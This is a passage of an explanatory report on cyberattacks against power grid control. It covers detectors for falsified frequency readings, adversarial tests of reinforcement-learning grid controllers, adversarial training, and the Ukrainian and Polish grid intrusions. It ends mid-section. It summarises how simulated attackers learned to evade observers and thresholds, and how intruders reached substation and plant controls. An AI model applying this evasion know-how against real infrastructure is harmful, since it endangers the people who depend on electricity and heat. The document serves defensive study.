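A model-based observer is a set of equations for the region's generators and power exchanges that runs alongside the real grid. At each cycle it estimates the state of the region, calculates what the meters should show and compares this with the actual readings. It also checks whether the readings change over time in a physically possible way, whereas the residual test only covers a single moment. An unknown input observer does this without data on customer demand, which operators rarely have in real time. In the KTH simulation, it needed readings from two further cycles before it could judge a moment, a delay of four seconds.

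Shereen and colleagues compared this observer with the ACE threshold and with two neural networks. They report the area under the curve, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. This is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

| Simulated attack | Average peak deviation (hertz) | Observer | ACE threshold | Autoencoder | Supervised network |
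|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores detectors | 0.79 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the observer | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the ACE threshold | 0.34 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids both | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.9995 |

Programs that trained against only the observer or only the ACE threshold were fully detectable by the other. Running both detectors therefore limits an attacker to a much smaller effect, and an attacker who does not know which detectors are running is likely to fail. The program that trained against both mostly evaded both. With thresholds set so that one normal run in a thousand caused an alarm, the observer caught 27.6 percent of its attacks and the ACE threshold caught 1.1 percent. Adding up the observer's residuals over time improved detection little, because the residuals in attacked runs were no larger on average than those in normal runs.

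An observer also depends on the accuracy of its equations. When the grid's real parameters were 20 percent higher than both the operator and the attacker believed, the observer's score against the last attack in the table fell from 0.56 to 0.38, and the ACE threshold's fell from 0.54 to 0.05. A score below 0.5 means that the attacked runs looked more normal to the detector than the unattacked ones.

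Du, Wang and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Cyber Attacks in Power System AGC Using a Drifted Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process*, avoid the need for known parameters by estimating them from the measurements. They treat the region as a system that random changes in demand keep disturbing and that its controls keep pulling back towards balance. For a single quantity x with an average of μ, the equation is

dx = −k(x − μ)dt + σdW

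where k is the strength of the pull, dW is a random disturbance and σ is its size. Suppose that frequency deviations in a region normally halve every ten seconds, which corresponds to a k of about 0.07 per second. If the latest data suggest that they halve every 30 seconds, k has dropped to about 0.02, and something other than demand may be affecting the readings. The detector follows several such values at once and raises an alarm when one leaves its usual band. The band adjusts as demand changes.

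In the comparison, this method caught coordinated attacks that an observer missed and was faster than an autoencoder. An intruder who knew about the method might try to keep the estimated values normal, much as the KTH program did with the observer's residuals.

### Detectors that learn from examples

A supervised classifier learns from data labelled as normal or attacked. The supervised network in the KTH study performed almost perfectly, even when the model parameters were wrong. But it was trained on 800 runs of each kind of attack and tested on 200 more of the same kinds. Shereen and colleagues warn that such classifiers usually do worse on attacks missing from their training data, and that accurately labelled data from real grids may be hard to get.

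An autoencoder is a neural network trained on normal measurements, so it needs no examples of attacks. It compresses the measurements into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstructs them. It learns to reconstruct the patterns it has seen, so a large error suggests unusual data. In principle, it can detect any new attack that looks unusual. In the KTH study, it scored only 0.78 against the program that avoided both of the other detectors, although that program had never trained against an autoencoder. A falsification that keeps other measures of abnormality low may also produce a small reconstruction error.

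Mohamed and Kundur compared an autoencoder and a classifier on records from their microgrid simulation. The autoencoder distinguished attacks from normal operation with 100 percent accuracy, and the classifier with 99.8 percent. The classifier was much better at distinguishing attacks that would trip a relay from everything else, with 98.6 percent accuracy compared with the autoencoder's 74.5 percent.

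The second result is weaker evidence than it seems for Mohamed and Kundur's suggestion that autoencoders raise false alarms about harmless events. The harmless events in the test were failed attacks, which made up about a quarter of the records. An autoencoder that flags them all, as it should, will score about 75 percent by this measure. A control room would probably want to know about a failed attack. The test contained no storms or plant failures, so it does not show that the classifier could recognise those as harmless.

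One proposal is to use the autoencoder and the classifier together. The autoencoder would first pass everything that looks normal, and the classifier would then classify the rest by whether it is likely to trip a relay. The combination reached 98.6 percent, the same as the classifier alone, but it would let an operator treat an unfamiliar event differently from a known danger.

### Detectors trained against a learning attacker

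A detector trained on a fixed set of attacks does not learn how an intruder might respond to it. In *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection*, later work at NREL, Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly (2024) trained an attacking program and a detector against each other. The attacker received rewards for disturbing the frequency of the simulated New England grid and a penalty when the detector caught it. The detector received rewards for identifying the inverter under attack, or for correctly reporting no attack.

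Across five repetitions of the training, the detector was right in 63 to 77 percent of its decisions, while a conventional detector trained beforehand on artificial attacks was right in 36 to 61 percent against the same attackers. The advantage was as small as 5 percentage points in two repetitions and about 35 in two others. The conventional detector did badly even though the attacker knew nothing about the attacks that detector had trained on.

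The new detector trained only against the attacks its opponent tried, and the opponent concentrated on a few inverters and kept changing its actions. When Chen and colleagues tested the detector on a simple attack that altered one inverter in the same way throughout, it did worse than the conventional detector for every inverter except the one its opponent had attacked most.

Starting the training from the conventional detector fixed much of this. The combined detector matched or beat the conventional one on the simple attacks. Against its own opponents, it was right in only 33 to 46 percent of its decisions, compared with 12 to 33 percent for the conventional detector. Those opponents had become harder to detect but caused about half as much disturbance. As in the KTH study, training against a detector made the attacks less noticeable and less harmful but did not stop them.

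### Probing the grid for a reply

Active probing makes a small secret change to the grid and checks whether the measurements respond as they should, whereas the other detectors only monitor. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for virtual power plants, which are companies or programs that coordinate many small devices such as home batteries and solar panels. Its method tests voltage rather than frequency. Shereen and colleagues mention earlier research that applied the same principle to automatic generation control.

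Suppose raising one battery's output by 10 kilowatts normally raises the voltage at a nearby house by 0.2 volts. The virtual power plant makes this change at a secret moment. If the reading at the house doesn't move, either the command did not reach the battery or the reading is not genuine. An intruder who sends believable old readings would not know when to add the 0.2 volts. The virtual power plant estimates the expected response from earlier tests of this kind, so it doesn't need a map of the local network, which usually belongs to another company.

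Algikar and colleagues simulated networks with 13 and 123 buses and three kinds of attack: false data, altered commands and blocked messages. A learning program chose the size of each probe, using a running estimate of the attacker's behaviour. They scored how well each method identified the type of attack, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their best version scored between 0.65 and 0.72 on the two networks, while methods that applied a fixed threshold to the residual scored below 0.3. The best version's score did not fall when the attacker's behaviour shifted during the test or when the researchers rewired the network after training.

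Simple random probes did nearly as well as the learned ones on the small network, scoring 0.61 to 0.67. The difference was smaller than the variation between runs, so most of the benefit may have come from probing itself. The learned probes had a clearer advantage on the large network, where random ones scored about 0.5.

The expected response depends on how the network is connected and loaded, and Algikar and colleagues warn that a sudden large change could make it wrong until the virtual power plant measures it again. They did not test the method against an intruder who learns to imitate the response or one who controls many devices in a coordinated way.

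### False alarms and delay

A detector that makes a decision every 4 seconds makes 21,600 decisions a day. If it wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1 percent of normal cases, operators will get about 22 false alarms daily, or almost one an hour.

The KTH study also used a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, but each of its decisions covered a 200-second period. With 432 periods in a day, this rate gives 0.43 false alarms a day, or about one every two days. The same percentage can therefore mean a fiftyfold difference in the number of alarms, so a published rate is of little use unless the paper also states what one decision covers.

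False alarms are a bigger problem because attacks are rare. If a region suffered one attack a year, a rate of 0.43 false alarms a day would produce about 160 false alarms for that one attack. Even if the detector never missed an attack, only about one alarm in 160 would be genuine, and operators might check alarms less closely after so many false ones.

One remedy is to raise an alarm only after several suspicious decisions in a row. If each decision had an independent 0.1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, requiring three in a row would cut false alarms from 22 a day to less than one a century. The true improvement would be much smaller, because whatever makes one reading unusual, such as a sudden change in demand, often affects the next few as well.

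The operator may also not have time to wait. Waiting for two more decisions at 4-second intervals adds 8 seconds, and the attacks on the simulated microgrid took less than 15 seconds. A large grid gives more time. In the KTH simulation, the detectors caught the crude attacks before they had any significant effect, but the evasive ones could continue for the full 200 seconds.

The detectors can't be ranked by their published scores because the studies set them different tasks. Shereen and colleagues judged whole attack periods, and Mohamed and Kundur judged short records. The NREL detector had to identify the right inverter every 0.06 seconds, and the probing method had to identify the type of attack. A detector that scores 70 percent on a harder task may be better than one that scores 99 percent on an easier task. Comparisons within each study are more reliable, and they show that detectors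 did much worse once the attacker had adapted to them or used methods absent from their training.

### Telling an attack from a storm, a fault or a plant trip

Changes in demand, power plant failures and intrusions can all alter the same measurements (*Glass-Box Deep Learning for FDIA Detection in Nonlinear Automatic Generation Control*, 2025). A detector that monitors only frequency has little basis for telling which of these caused a drop in the reading. It does better if it also checks whether other readings changed as the physics requires.

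In the example, suppose that the whole interconnected grid responds to a 0.1-hertz drop in frequency with 1,000 megawatts, of which the region provides its usual 100. When a 500-megawatt plant suddenly fails, the frequency falls to 59.95 hertz, and the region's other plants automatically add 50 megawatts. Before automatic generation control reacts, the readings would be as follows.

| Cause | Frequency reading (hertz) | Change in interchange (megawatts) | ACE (megawatts) |
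|---|---|---|---|
| 500-megawatt plant trips in the region | 59.95 | −450 | −500 |
| 500-megawatt plant trips elsewhere | 59.95 | +50 | 0 |
| False frequency reading | 59.95 | 0 | −50 |

The false reading shows a drop in frequency with no change in interchange. A real drop normally comes with such a change and could occur without one only by coincidence, for example if the region lost 50 megawatts at the same moment that its neighbours lost 450.

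The difference disappears once the plants have followed the false signal and added 50 megawatts. The interchange is then 50 megawatts above schedule and the area control error (ACE) is zero, exactly as if a plant had tripped elsewhere. A detector that examines only these inputs must therefore act within the first cycles or record the order in which the readings changed.

An intruder who can also falsify the interchange readings could imitate a real plant failure from the start. Evidence from outside the control loop is then more useful. When a plant really trips, its circuit breaker opens, its own meter drops to zero and frequency meters in neighbouring regions show the same fall. An intruder would have to falsify all of these signals consistently and at the same time.

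A short circuit is usually easier to recognise than a storm, because protective relays disconnect it and leave a record. During a storm, several lines may fail within minutes, meters may stop reporting, and the grid may enter conditions absent from the training data. An autoencoder trained on calm days will probably flag the whole storm as anomalous. A threshold that adapts to disturbed conditions, as Du and colleagues propose for changing demand, reduces such alarms but may let an intruder make larger falsifications undetected when the grid is weakest. Frequency controls often ignore very small deviations, and on quiet days this dead band can mask a small falsification.

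### What should happen after an alarm

The response to an alarm should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Shereen and colleagues considered an operator who reacts at once, either by disregarding the suspect measurements or by disconnecting customers to protect the grid. Disregarding a frequency reading does little harm if another meter can replace it. With one false alarm every two days, disconnecting customers after every alarm would be unreasonable.

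A sensible first step is to compare the suspect reading with an independent source, which software can do within one cycle. If they disagree, automatic generation control can use the independent reading while staff investigate. NERC's current standard requires operators to see quality flags when data used to calculate the area control error (ACE) is missing or invalid. A detector could flag a suspect reading in the same way, so that its warning appears where operators already look.

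If no trustworthy reading is available, the operator can hold the plants at their last setpoints or switch to another controller. Primary control would still respond to the true frequency. The older WECC standard required operators to adjust generation by hand whenever automatic generation control was not working, and to notify their regional coordinator if they were unable to calculate the ACE for more than 30 minutes. NERC's *Standard BAL-001-2* allows a region's ACE to remain outside its limit for up to 30 consecutive minutes, so a short pause to check the data need not break the rules.

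Holding plants at a fixed output is also risky, because demand keeps changing. An intruder who could set off false alarms at will could keep automatic generation control switched off. Operators would therefore need a fixed time limit on any pause and a clear test for when to trust the readings again. They should also keep the raw measurements from before the alarm, since investigators cannot tell from a detector's score alone whether a meter failed or someone changed its data.

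## A learned congestion controller tested with altered inputs

False data that gets past the detectors reaches the person or program that runs the grid. Researchers alter a learned controller's inputs in simulation to find out how it would respond. Three researchers at INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, describe such a test in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025). The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI to be robust but gives no detailed method for measuring robustness, and the researchers wanted to supply one.

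The task is congestion management, which means keeping every line below its limit. In the intended use, a human dispatcher monitors the grid every five minutes and the AI recommends a remedy, along with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can accept the recommendation, ask for an explanation or look for another solution.

### The simulator and its contests

The test ran in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the French transmission operator. Grid2Op simulates a grid in five-minute steps. At each step, a program called an agent receives data on the grid's power flows, generation, demand and connections. It can then regroup the connections inside a substation, switch a line on or off, change power plant output, or use batteries if the grid has any.

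Under the rules that Van der Sar and colleagues describe, an agent can by default change only one substation and one line per step, and must then wait before changing the same one again. A line's loading is its flow divided by its limit, so a line carrying 308 megawatts with a limit of 300 has a loading of 1.03. A line whose loading stays above 1 for too long disconnects automatically. The run ends if a customer or a power plant loses its connection to the grid. Grid2Op handles voltage and the balance between supply and demand, so these tests don't cover frequency control.

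RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network contests in 2019, using a grid with 14 buses. In 2020 the contests moved to a grid with 36 substations and about 65,000 possible actions, and then to one with 118 substations. Later that year, they added an opponent that disconnects power lines. In 2021, agents could also raise an alarm to warn of a likely failure, and lost points if they failed without warning. The 2022 and 2023 contests added the large share of wind and solar power that planners expect by 2050.

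In all these contests, the opponent attacked equipment but did not falsify measurements. A win therefore shows that an agent can cope with a lost line, but does not show whether it can cope with a false reading.

### Three sources of altered inputs

Tjhay and colleagues tested one pre-trained agent that comes with Grid2Op. The team that won the 2023 contest built on the same kind of agent. The test used the 14-bus grid. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes a version of this grid with 20 lines, six generators and 11 points of demand. The agent ran 35 times, each for up to 8,064 steps, or 28 simulated days.

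The first source, random errors, imitates faults in SCADA or state estimation. At each step, one more reading goes wrong with a fixed probability, set between 20 and 100 percent. The error sets the reading to zero one time in five and otherwise multiplies it by a random factor. Each error lasts 30 minutes on average, so at the highest rate about six readings are wrong at any time.

The second source shifts every reading by no more than 10 percent, in a direction chosen to make the agent rate its best action lower. The perturbing program chooses the directions using a gradient, which measures how strongly the agent's rating of an action responds to a small change in each input. The program has no access to the agent's internals, so it estimates the gradient from the agent's responses.

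The direction of changes to the readings matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent rates its best action 0.2 points above the next best, and a 10 percent change in any one of 50 readings moves that gap by 0.01. If the readings change up or down at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the gap typically moves by about 0.07. If the changes all favour the next best action, the gap moves by 0.5 and the agent picks the wrong action.

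The third source is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded for reducing the agent's performance. It learns both when and how to interfere. It can do nothing, replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, or apply a gradient-based change of up to 10 percent that steers the agent towards a particular action.

Tjhay and colleagues left out attacks on the model itself because they assumed operators keep it on secure systems and can restore it quickly. Their results therefore don't cover cases where someone replaces the model or changes a line limit without permission.

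### Effects on the agent

The main measures are the agent's total reward and the number of steps before the grid fails, both compared with the same agent's results on true inputs. Two other measures are how often the altered inputs changed the agent's action and how similar the new action was to the original. The similarity score is 1 for identical actions and 0 for actions with nothing in common. Two actions that connect the same end of a line to different busbars in the same substation score 0.75.

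| Source of altered inputs | Reward and survival, as a percentage of normal | Changed actions per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | Above 90 in most tests, lower at the highest rate | 6.1 to 33.7 | 0.004 to 0.005 |
| Gradient-based changes | Above 90 | 1.7 | 0.240 |
| Trained attacker | Below 30 | 53.4 | 0.025 |

An agent that normally kept the grid running for 1,000 steps, or three and a half days, would fail within 25 hours against the trained attacker.

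Timing probably matters more to this result than the number of changed actions. The trained attacker changed about 15 actions a day and random errors at their highest rate changed about ten, a difference too small to explain by itself why the attacker did far more damage. Agents of this kind usually do nothing until a line comes close to its limit, so one wrong action at such a moment can do more damage than many at quiet times.

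Random errors made the agent less efficient, which the survival figures don't reflect. Its reward per action dropped well below normal, meaning it acted more often to achieve about the same result. In a real grid, unnecessary switching and redispatch would cost money. Under gradient-based changes, however, reward per action rose above 120 percent of normal.

The test also showed that gradient-based changes were most likely to alter the agent's action when they affected the flows on certain lines or the demand at substation 9. An operator could use such results to decide which measurements to protect first, but would have to repeat the test for a different agent.

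### How well the agent recovered

To measure resilience, Tjhay and colleagues compared the agent's reward at each step with its reward in an undisturbed run. They timed how long the reward took to fall to its lowest point and then to recover to its highest point after that, and calculated the area between the two reward curves. If an agent earns 2 points less than in the undisturbed run at each of 50 steps, and 1 point less at each of the next 50, the area is 150.

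These measures barely distinguished the trained attacker from ordinary faults. For all sources, the decline took 35 to 40 hours on average and the recovery 33 to 44 hours. The area per 1,000 steps was about 10 for gradient-based changes, 109 for the trained attacker, and between 47 and 146 for random errors. The area did not rise steadily with the rate of random errors, which suggests that the figures are noisy. The measures may also be flawed because a grid that has already failed has no recovery to measure.

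Comparing the grid's true state with its state in the undisturbed run was more informative. On average, the grid took 88 hours to recover under the trained attacker, compared with 24 to 28 hours under random errors and 38 hours under gradient-based changes. Recovery times varied widely between individual cases. In one run with the trained attacker, the grid recovered from a large disturbance in about 100 minutes, then took 17 hours to recover from a smaller one.

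All these figures describe an agent recovering by itself while the interference continues. A control room's resilience would also depend on how soon staff noticed the problem and took over, which the test did not cover.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The trained attacker had more freedom than the gradient-based program, because the 10 percent limit applied to its gradient-based changes but not to the zeros and very large numbers it inserted. Random errors could also exceed 10 percent, but they were unplanned. The attacker's success may therefore come from learning when to attack, from making larger changes, or from both. A fairer test would limit all of the trained attacker's changes to 10 percent, and would also insert zeros and very large numbers at random as often as the attacker did, but Tjhay and colleagues report neither.

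Ordinary data checks might also stop the larger changes. A range check would reject a flow far beyond what any line can carry, and a false zero would contradict the reading from the meter at the other end of the line. Tjhay and colleagues describe no such checks, so the result below 30 percent shows what could happen if nothing screens the agent's inputs.

The 10 percent limit is also questionable. Tjhay and colleagues took it from *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), which they cite for the claim that state estimation cannot detect changes up to this size. But changes this small can fail the residual test if they contradict each other. In the earlier three-bus grid, changing the true readings of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 by 10 percent to 0.11, 0.18 and 0.11 gives a residual of about 0.023, which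 is above the alarm threshold of 0.02. An intruder who alters the data after state estimation, on its way to the agent, would avoid this test. A grid operator would therefore need to check the data again where it enters the agent.

The simulation also had no human dispatcher who could refuse a strange recommendation, so the agent's actions took effect directly. A dispatcher would help most if they had a separate source of information, because a harmful recommendation could look sensible if the control room's screens showed the same false readings.

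The evidence comes from one agent on one small grid, and the published averages have no margins of error. It shows that a learned controller can do well under random faults and still fail against a deliberate attack, but not how likely such a failure is on a real grid.

### Earlier attacks on learned controllers

Zheng and colleagues warned in 2021 that small changes to input data can lead to drastically different control decisions. They used gradients to create these changes and to find the moments when an attack would do the most harm.

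In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) tested an agent in the contest simulator with the gradient method that Tjhay and colleagues later adopted. The agent's average reward fell by more than 75 percent, whereas the same method hardly affected the INESC TEC agent. Differences between the agents may explain this. The earlier one survived only about 18 steps on average even with true data, and it rated its best few actions almost equally. When ratings are that close, small changes to the inputs can more easily change which action the agent chooses, as in the example with 50 readings.

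Chen and colleagues also compared two learned controllers with a conventional one on a voltage task in a simulated 39-bus grid. The conventional controller calculated its actions from a simplified model of the grid. When inputs were changed by up to 5 percent, the conventional controller's average reward fell from −1.41 to −2.44. The learned controllers' average rewards fell further, from −1.42 to −8.21 for one and from −2.91 to −15.44 for the other.

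In another simulation, by contrast, attacks moved the voltage less with learned controllers than with conventional ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, by Shereen, Kazari and Dán, studied voltage control in a microgrid with four generators. An attacker trained against each controller pushed the voltage away from its target by 16.6 percent with the standard conventional controller, 13.3 percent with a version designed to resist false data, and 4.8 and 6.8 percent with the two learned controllers.

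Shereen and colleagues suggest that the learned controllers were harder to learn to attack because their actions were more random. That advantage may not last against a better attacker. An attack trained on the standard conventional controller caused a deviation of 6.6 percent in the stronger learned controller, more than the attack trained on the learned controller itself. Together, the two studies give no reason to assume that learned controllers are always weaker or always stronger than conventional ones.

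*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker that disconnected lines in a simulated grid but did not falsify the data. It could disconnect a line once every 50 steps, and could target only about a sixth of the lines. Without an attacker, the agent that won a contest in late 2020 kept the grid running for all 864 steps, or three days. It lasted 104 steps when lines were disconnected at random and seven steps against an attacker trained to choose which lines to disconnect.

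An attacker trained on one contest agent also worked against another, cutting the second agent's survival from 451 steps to 98. Keeping a controller's code secret is therefore weak protection. The agent that scored better in normal operation did worse under attack, so an operator cannot judge robustness from ordinary performance.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a controller to attacks while it is still learning. In mathematical terms, the developer looks for

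max over θ of the min over φ of J(θ, φ)

where θ stands for the controller's parameters, φ for the attacker's, and J for the controller's expected reward. The inner part finds the most harmful attack on a given controller, and the outer part finds the controller that does best under its own worst attack. Suppose controller A scores 100 normally and 20 under its worst attack, while controller B scores 95 and 70. Ordinary training favours A, and adversarial training favours B.

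Training the attacker and the agent in turn is slow, so Pan and colleagues trained the attacker first and then kept it fixed. They gave a contest-winning agent 100 rounds of normal training, followed by 100 rounds in which the attacker disconnected lines. The table shows how many of the 864 steps the agent survived on a grid with 36 substations.

| Attacker during training | No attack | Random line losses | Trained attacker |
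|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Trained | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Training against the strong attacker helped in every test, including normal operation, but training against random line losses gave no protection against that attacker. Even the best agent lasted little more than a day under attack, and Pan and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it, as a determined opponent would.

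*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) applies the method to false readings. Its agent controls inverters, batteries and other voltage equipment on a simulated local network with 123 buses, making one decision an hour. The agent loses points for voltage deviations, energy losses and frequent switching.

1. The agent practises on true readings for the first 1,000 of 9,000 simulated days. Strong attacks before this point can make the training unstable.
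2. After that, a second program alters the voltage readings about half the time, by up to 10 percent of normal voltage. It can see inside the agent, and it picks changes that push the agent towards the action it rates worst.
3. The simulator calculates the reward from the true state of the network.
4. The agent updates its ratings using the altered readings and the true reward, and the cycle repeats.

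Chung and Zhang trained one agent without attacks, one against an attack that calculates its change to the inputs in a single step, and one against an attack that refines its change over 20 steps. They then tested each agent for 50 simulated days. Rewards closer to zero are better, and a violation is one bus outside the allowed voltage range in one hour.

| Attack during training | Reward, no attack | Reward, one-step attack | Reward, 20-step attack | Violations, 20-step attack |
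|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| One-step | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 257 |
| 20-step | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 |

The agent trained against the stronger attack kept the voltage within limits under both attacks, while the one trained against the weaker attack did so only under that attack. This matches Pan and colleagues' finding on line losses that the attack used in training needs to be at least as strong as the one the operator fears.

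Robustness came with a slightly higher reward in normal operation. This may be because the agent trained without attacks was a poor standard of comparison, as it caused 650 violations on true data. The known drawbacks of robustness are extra computing and possibly slower learning. The agent trained against the 20-step attack also switched equipment about 40 percent more often under the one-step attack than under the attack it had trained on. Chung and Zhang do not report how often it switched in normal operation, so the added wear on equipment is unknown.

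Their tests used the same two attacks as the training, with the same 10 percent limit. They did not include readings stuck at zero, very large values or an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, the kind that defeated the INESC TEC agent. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey covering many fields, cites evidence that more sophisticated attacks can still succeed against the latest defences.

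Adversarial training, like training on noisy data, offers little protection against false readings that match a normal state of the grid. To guard against them, a controller would have to act as if the grid were in danger whenever the readings showed that state, including on the many days when they were true.

### Tests on larger grids

Recent simulations on larger transmission grids have mostly tested how controllers handle the loss of equipment. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* tests agents on a grid with 118 buses, where an opponent can disconnect up to three lines at a time but does not falsify data. *Real time resilient power system operation with defender attacker* (2026) trains a controller against an attacker on grids with 30 and 118 buses, and reports less unserved energy when up to three parts of the grid fail.

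*FLARE* (October 2026) does test poor data, but on a local power network and with a different kind of AI, the language models behind chatbots. Five of these models had to restore power after an outage using degraded readings. Separate software checked each proposal against the physics of the network and rejected 15,706, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe. Giving the models the true state of the network changed their results only slightly, so bad data was probably not the main cause of their mistakes.

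It is hard to predict from the 14-bus test how a learned controller would handle false data on a national grid. A larger grid has more readings, and many small changes chosen to act in the same direction add up faster than random ones. If the earlier example had 500 readings instead of 50, the typical effect of random changes would grow about threefold, from 0.07 to 0.22, and the effect of chosen changes would grow tenfold, from 0.5 to 5. But the intruder would have to alter all 500 readings at once, which would be very difficult at the meters and much easier at the single point where all the readings enter the controller.

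## Intruders who acted as grid operators in Ukraine and Poland

The attacks described so far were theoretical, simulated or carried out in a laboratory, but intruders have also broken into working electricity systems. In the best-documented cases, they gained the access of an operator or administrator and could send commands that the equipment would carry out, so they did not need false measurements. Three such incidents are the power cuts in Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016, and a group of attacks on Polish energy sites in December 2025.

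### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. They struck all three companies within 30 minutes, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. The report draws on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations. The American investigators could not examine the technical evidence themselves, but the interviews and documents supported one another. The US government has since attributed the attack to the Russian state.

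The fullest public analysis is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. It found that the intruders had apparently been inside the companies' office networks for more than six months. They got in through emails with infected attachments, collected staff passwords, and used these to enter the control networks over the companies' own remote-access connections. The three companies ran different control software, so the intruders had to learn to operate each system.

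On the day of the attack, the intruders locked the operators out of their workstations and opened circuit breakers through the control software. E-ISAC and SANS counted at least 27 disconnected substations and thought the true number was higher. One company alone had reported 30, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020) puts the total at about 53.

The intruders caused the outage by operating the control system directly, and used malware to gain access and to slow the repair. E-ISAC and SANS concluded that none of the malware found on the companies' computers, which early reports had blamed, could have caused the outage by itself. The intruders erased workstations and servers, and disabled the devices that relayed commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even from a recovered control room. They also scheduled shutdowns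 of backup power supplies and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

The companies sent staff to operate the substations by hand and restored power in less than four hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Two months later, all three companies were still operating under constraints. E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's consumers.

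### Ukraine, December 2016

At 23:53 on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation outside Kyiv lost all power. Ukrenergo, the national transmission operator, said one distribution company lost 144.9 megawatts of load and another lost 58 (UNIAN, *Serious power failure reported in Kyiv region over weekend, reasons named*). UNIAN later reported that the combined loss was about a fifth of Kyiv's consumption at that hour. Fewer customers lost power than in 2015, but the lost load was larger.

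Staff switched the equipment to manual mode, began restoring supply after 30 minutes and finished within 75 minutes, according to a statement by Ukrenergo's head in Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016). Ukrenergo also moved all its automated facilities to local control until the official investigation was over, a sensible precaution because nobody yet knew how the intruders had got in or what else they could reach.

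Ukrenergo later confirmed that a cyberattack caused the outage. A security researcher who helped investigate it said the intruders had attacked more than they managed to disrupt, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Ukraine's power outage was a cyber attack*.

The role of malware is less certain than many accounts suggest. The security company Dragos stated in *CRASHOVERRIDE* that the attackers used a program of that name to carry out the attack. The program could find grid equipment on a network and command it to open breakers, and it contained two activation dates, one of them 17 December 2016. But E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) rates its involvement as "possibly true", or 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, because Ukrenergo had not confirmed finding it. E-ISAC and SANS also note that anyone with enough access to install the program could probably have opened the breakers with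 Ukrenergo's own tools. They thought the attack might have been a test or a demonstration.

If the program caused the outage, it did work that took several people in 2015. Idaho National Laboratory warns that such software could shorten the preparation for an attack and be adapted to attack other companies whose equipment uses the same communication standards.

The program also tried and failed to disable protective relays. Dragos believes the power cut was meant as a first step towards physical damage, which did not occur. If the program had disabled the relays, the quick manual restoration might have been the most dangerous moment, because a line that staff reconnect without a working relay may stay connected during a short circuit.

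### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, described most of these attacks in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (January 2026). It disclosed the attack on the smaller heat and power plant in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026), where it called the campaign the first purely destructive cyberattack on Poland's energy sector.

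The intruders entered the wind and solar farms through remote-access devices that were exposed to the internet and did not require two-factor authentication. Many of the controllers behind these devices still had default passwords. The intruders logged in to the controllers and disabled them by deleting files or installing corrupted software. The distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms, but the farms kept generating. The transmission operator saw no effect on the grid's stability, and analyses indicated that even losing all 30 farms would not have threatened it. CERT Polska said the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation, so their restraint or lack of preparation may have mattered as much as any defence.

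At the larger plant, which supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, the intruders tried to erase the company's computers. Security software stopped the erasing program after it had started on more than 100 machines, and stopped a second attempt later that day.

The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, went further. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces it to one of the wind farms. A distribution company used a private mobile-data network to communicate with energy sites, and a configuration error let any device on that network contact any other. A controller at the plant was on the same network and still had its default password.

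At about 7:00 a.m., the intruders stopped several of the plant's industrial controllers and set new passwords on them. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Staff began recovery at about 7:30, while the intruders were still active in the network. The staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the programs from backups. The interruption was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

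Investigators disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska linked the attacks it described in January to a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos linked them with moderate confidence to a different group. The attacks were formally attributed to the Federal Security Service in July, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, but CERT Polska has not attributed the attack on the smaller plant.

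### Why the equipment obeyed

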